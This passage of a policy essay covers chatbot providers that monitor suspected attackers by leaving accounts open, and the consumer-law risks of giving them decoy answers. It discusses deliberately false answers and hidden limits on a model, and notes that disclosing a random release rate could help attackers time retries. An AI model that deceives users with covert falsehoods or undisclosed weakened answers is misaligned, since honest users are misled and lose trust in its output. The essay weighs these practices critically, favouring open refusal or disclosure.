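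A threshold like OpenAI's old one makes the opposite mistake by requiring too much detail. By the time a user has described a target, a weapon and a date, it may be too late for a warning, and many attackers will never describe all three to a chatbot. A better rule would weigh both how serious and how likely a threat is, and would let a named victim or access to weapons make up for a missing date.

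The EU already imposes a duty of this kind on some companies. Its Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store content for their users, to tell the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is debatable whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. In the United States, federal law on stored communications allows but does not require the companies it covers to give the authorities a user's messages in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury.

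A provider should set its own rules before courts settle these questions. Before it approves any observation, it should decide who can contact the police or a victim. That person shouldn't need permission from the investigators or the public relations team. If an analyst thinks someone is in danger, the observation should end unless the police take charge.

If a company leaves an account open at the request of US police, a court may treat the company as an agent of the police, who might then need a warrant for what it collects. The company should get any such request in writing and have a lawyer check it.

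### What users are told

Companies generally tell users in their terms and privacy policies that staff may review conversations to detect abuse. In August 2025, two months after it banned Van Rootselaar's account, OpenAI also announced that people might read conversations in which users planned to harm others, and that it might refer imminent threats to the police. Users couldn't tell from such statements that a company might recognise an attack and let it continue, or that an answer might be deliberately false.

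Consumer protection law makes the second omission riskier. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against statements or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. EU law on unfair commercial practices has a similar test. Neither mentions decoy answers, but a customer who pays for accurate information and gets a deliberate falsehood has an obvious complaint. The company's best defence is that it gave decoys only to criminals, but that defence fails if an honest customer received one.

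Disclosing altered answers in the terms of service might not satisfy consumer law, because fine print doesn't necessarily correct a misleading impression. Anthropic disclosed its hidden limits on Fable 5 in the launch documentation, but a user who got a weaker answer still couldn't tell that the limits had caused it. A clear notice with each altered answer would solve the legal problem, but it would also tell an attacker that the answer was a decoy. A company that wants to stay within consumer law should therefore prefer to refuse openly, or to answer with a weaker model and tell the user.

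Canada's Bill C-34 lists harmful chatbot behaviour, including posing as a human being or a licensed professional. The list doesn't include giving false answers to suspected attackers, though regulations could add to it later.

The FTC has started to examine what AI companies say about safety. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. A subpoena doesn't show that a company broke the law, but a company that lets attacks run should expect a regulator to compare its internal approvals with its public promises.

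### What a provider can publish

A provider can be open about permissive monitoring without helping attackers. It could add a notice like this to its terms: "If we suspect serious misuse, we may delay closing an account while we investigate. We never do this for requests about weapons of mass destruction or child sexual abuse." Most attackers already assume someone may be watching, so they would learn little from this.

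Each year it could also publish:

- how many sessions it deliberately allowed, by subject;
- the longest time it left an account open;
- how many times it warned victims or the police;
- how many of the users turned out to be innocent;
- what harm it knows the sessions caused.

The developer should withhold the prompts, the signs that exposed the attackers and the thresholds of its classifiers. It should also withhold the exact rate of any random release, because attackers could use that rate to work out how many times to retry. It can describe a technique in general terms once a fix is in place.

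Existing laws separate what regulators see from what the public sees. SB 53 lets a company remove details from its published safety documents to protect public safety or its own security. The company must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why. Incident reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the state will publish an anonymised summary each year. Bill C-34 would similarly give the regulator the circumstances of police notifications but keep them out of a company's published safety plan.

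A provider could handle permissive monitoring the same way, by publishing the totals and letting an outside auditor read the approvals. The auditor could then check whether the provider followed its own limits, which the public can't do from the totals alone.
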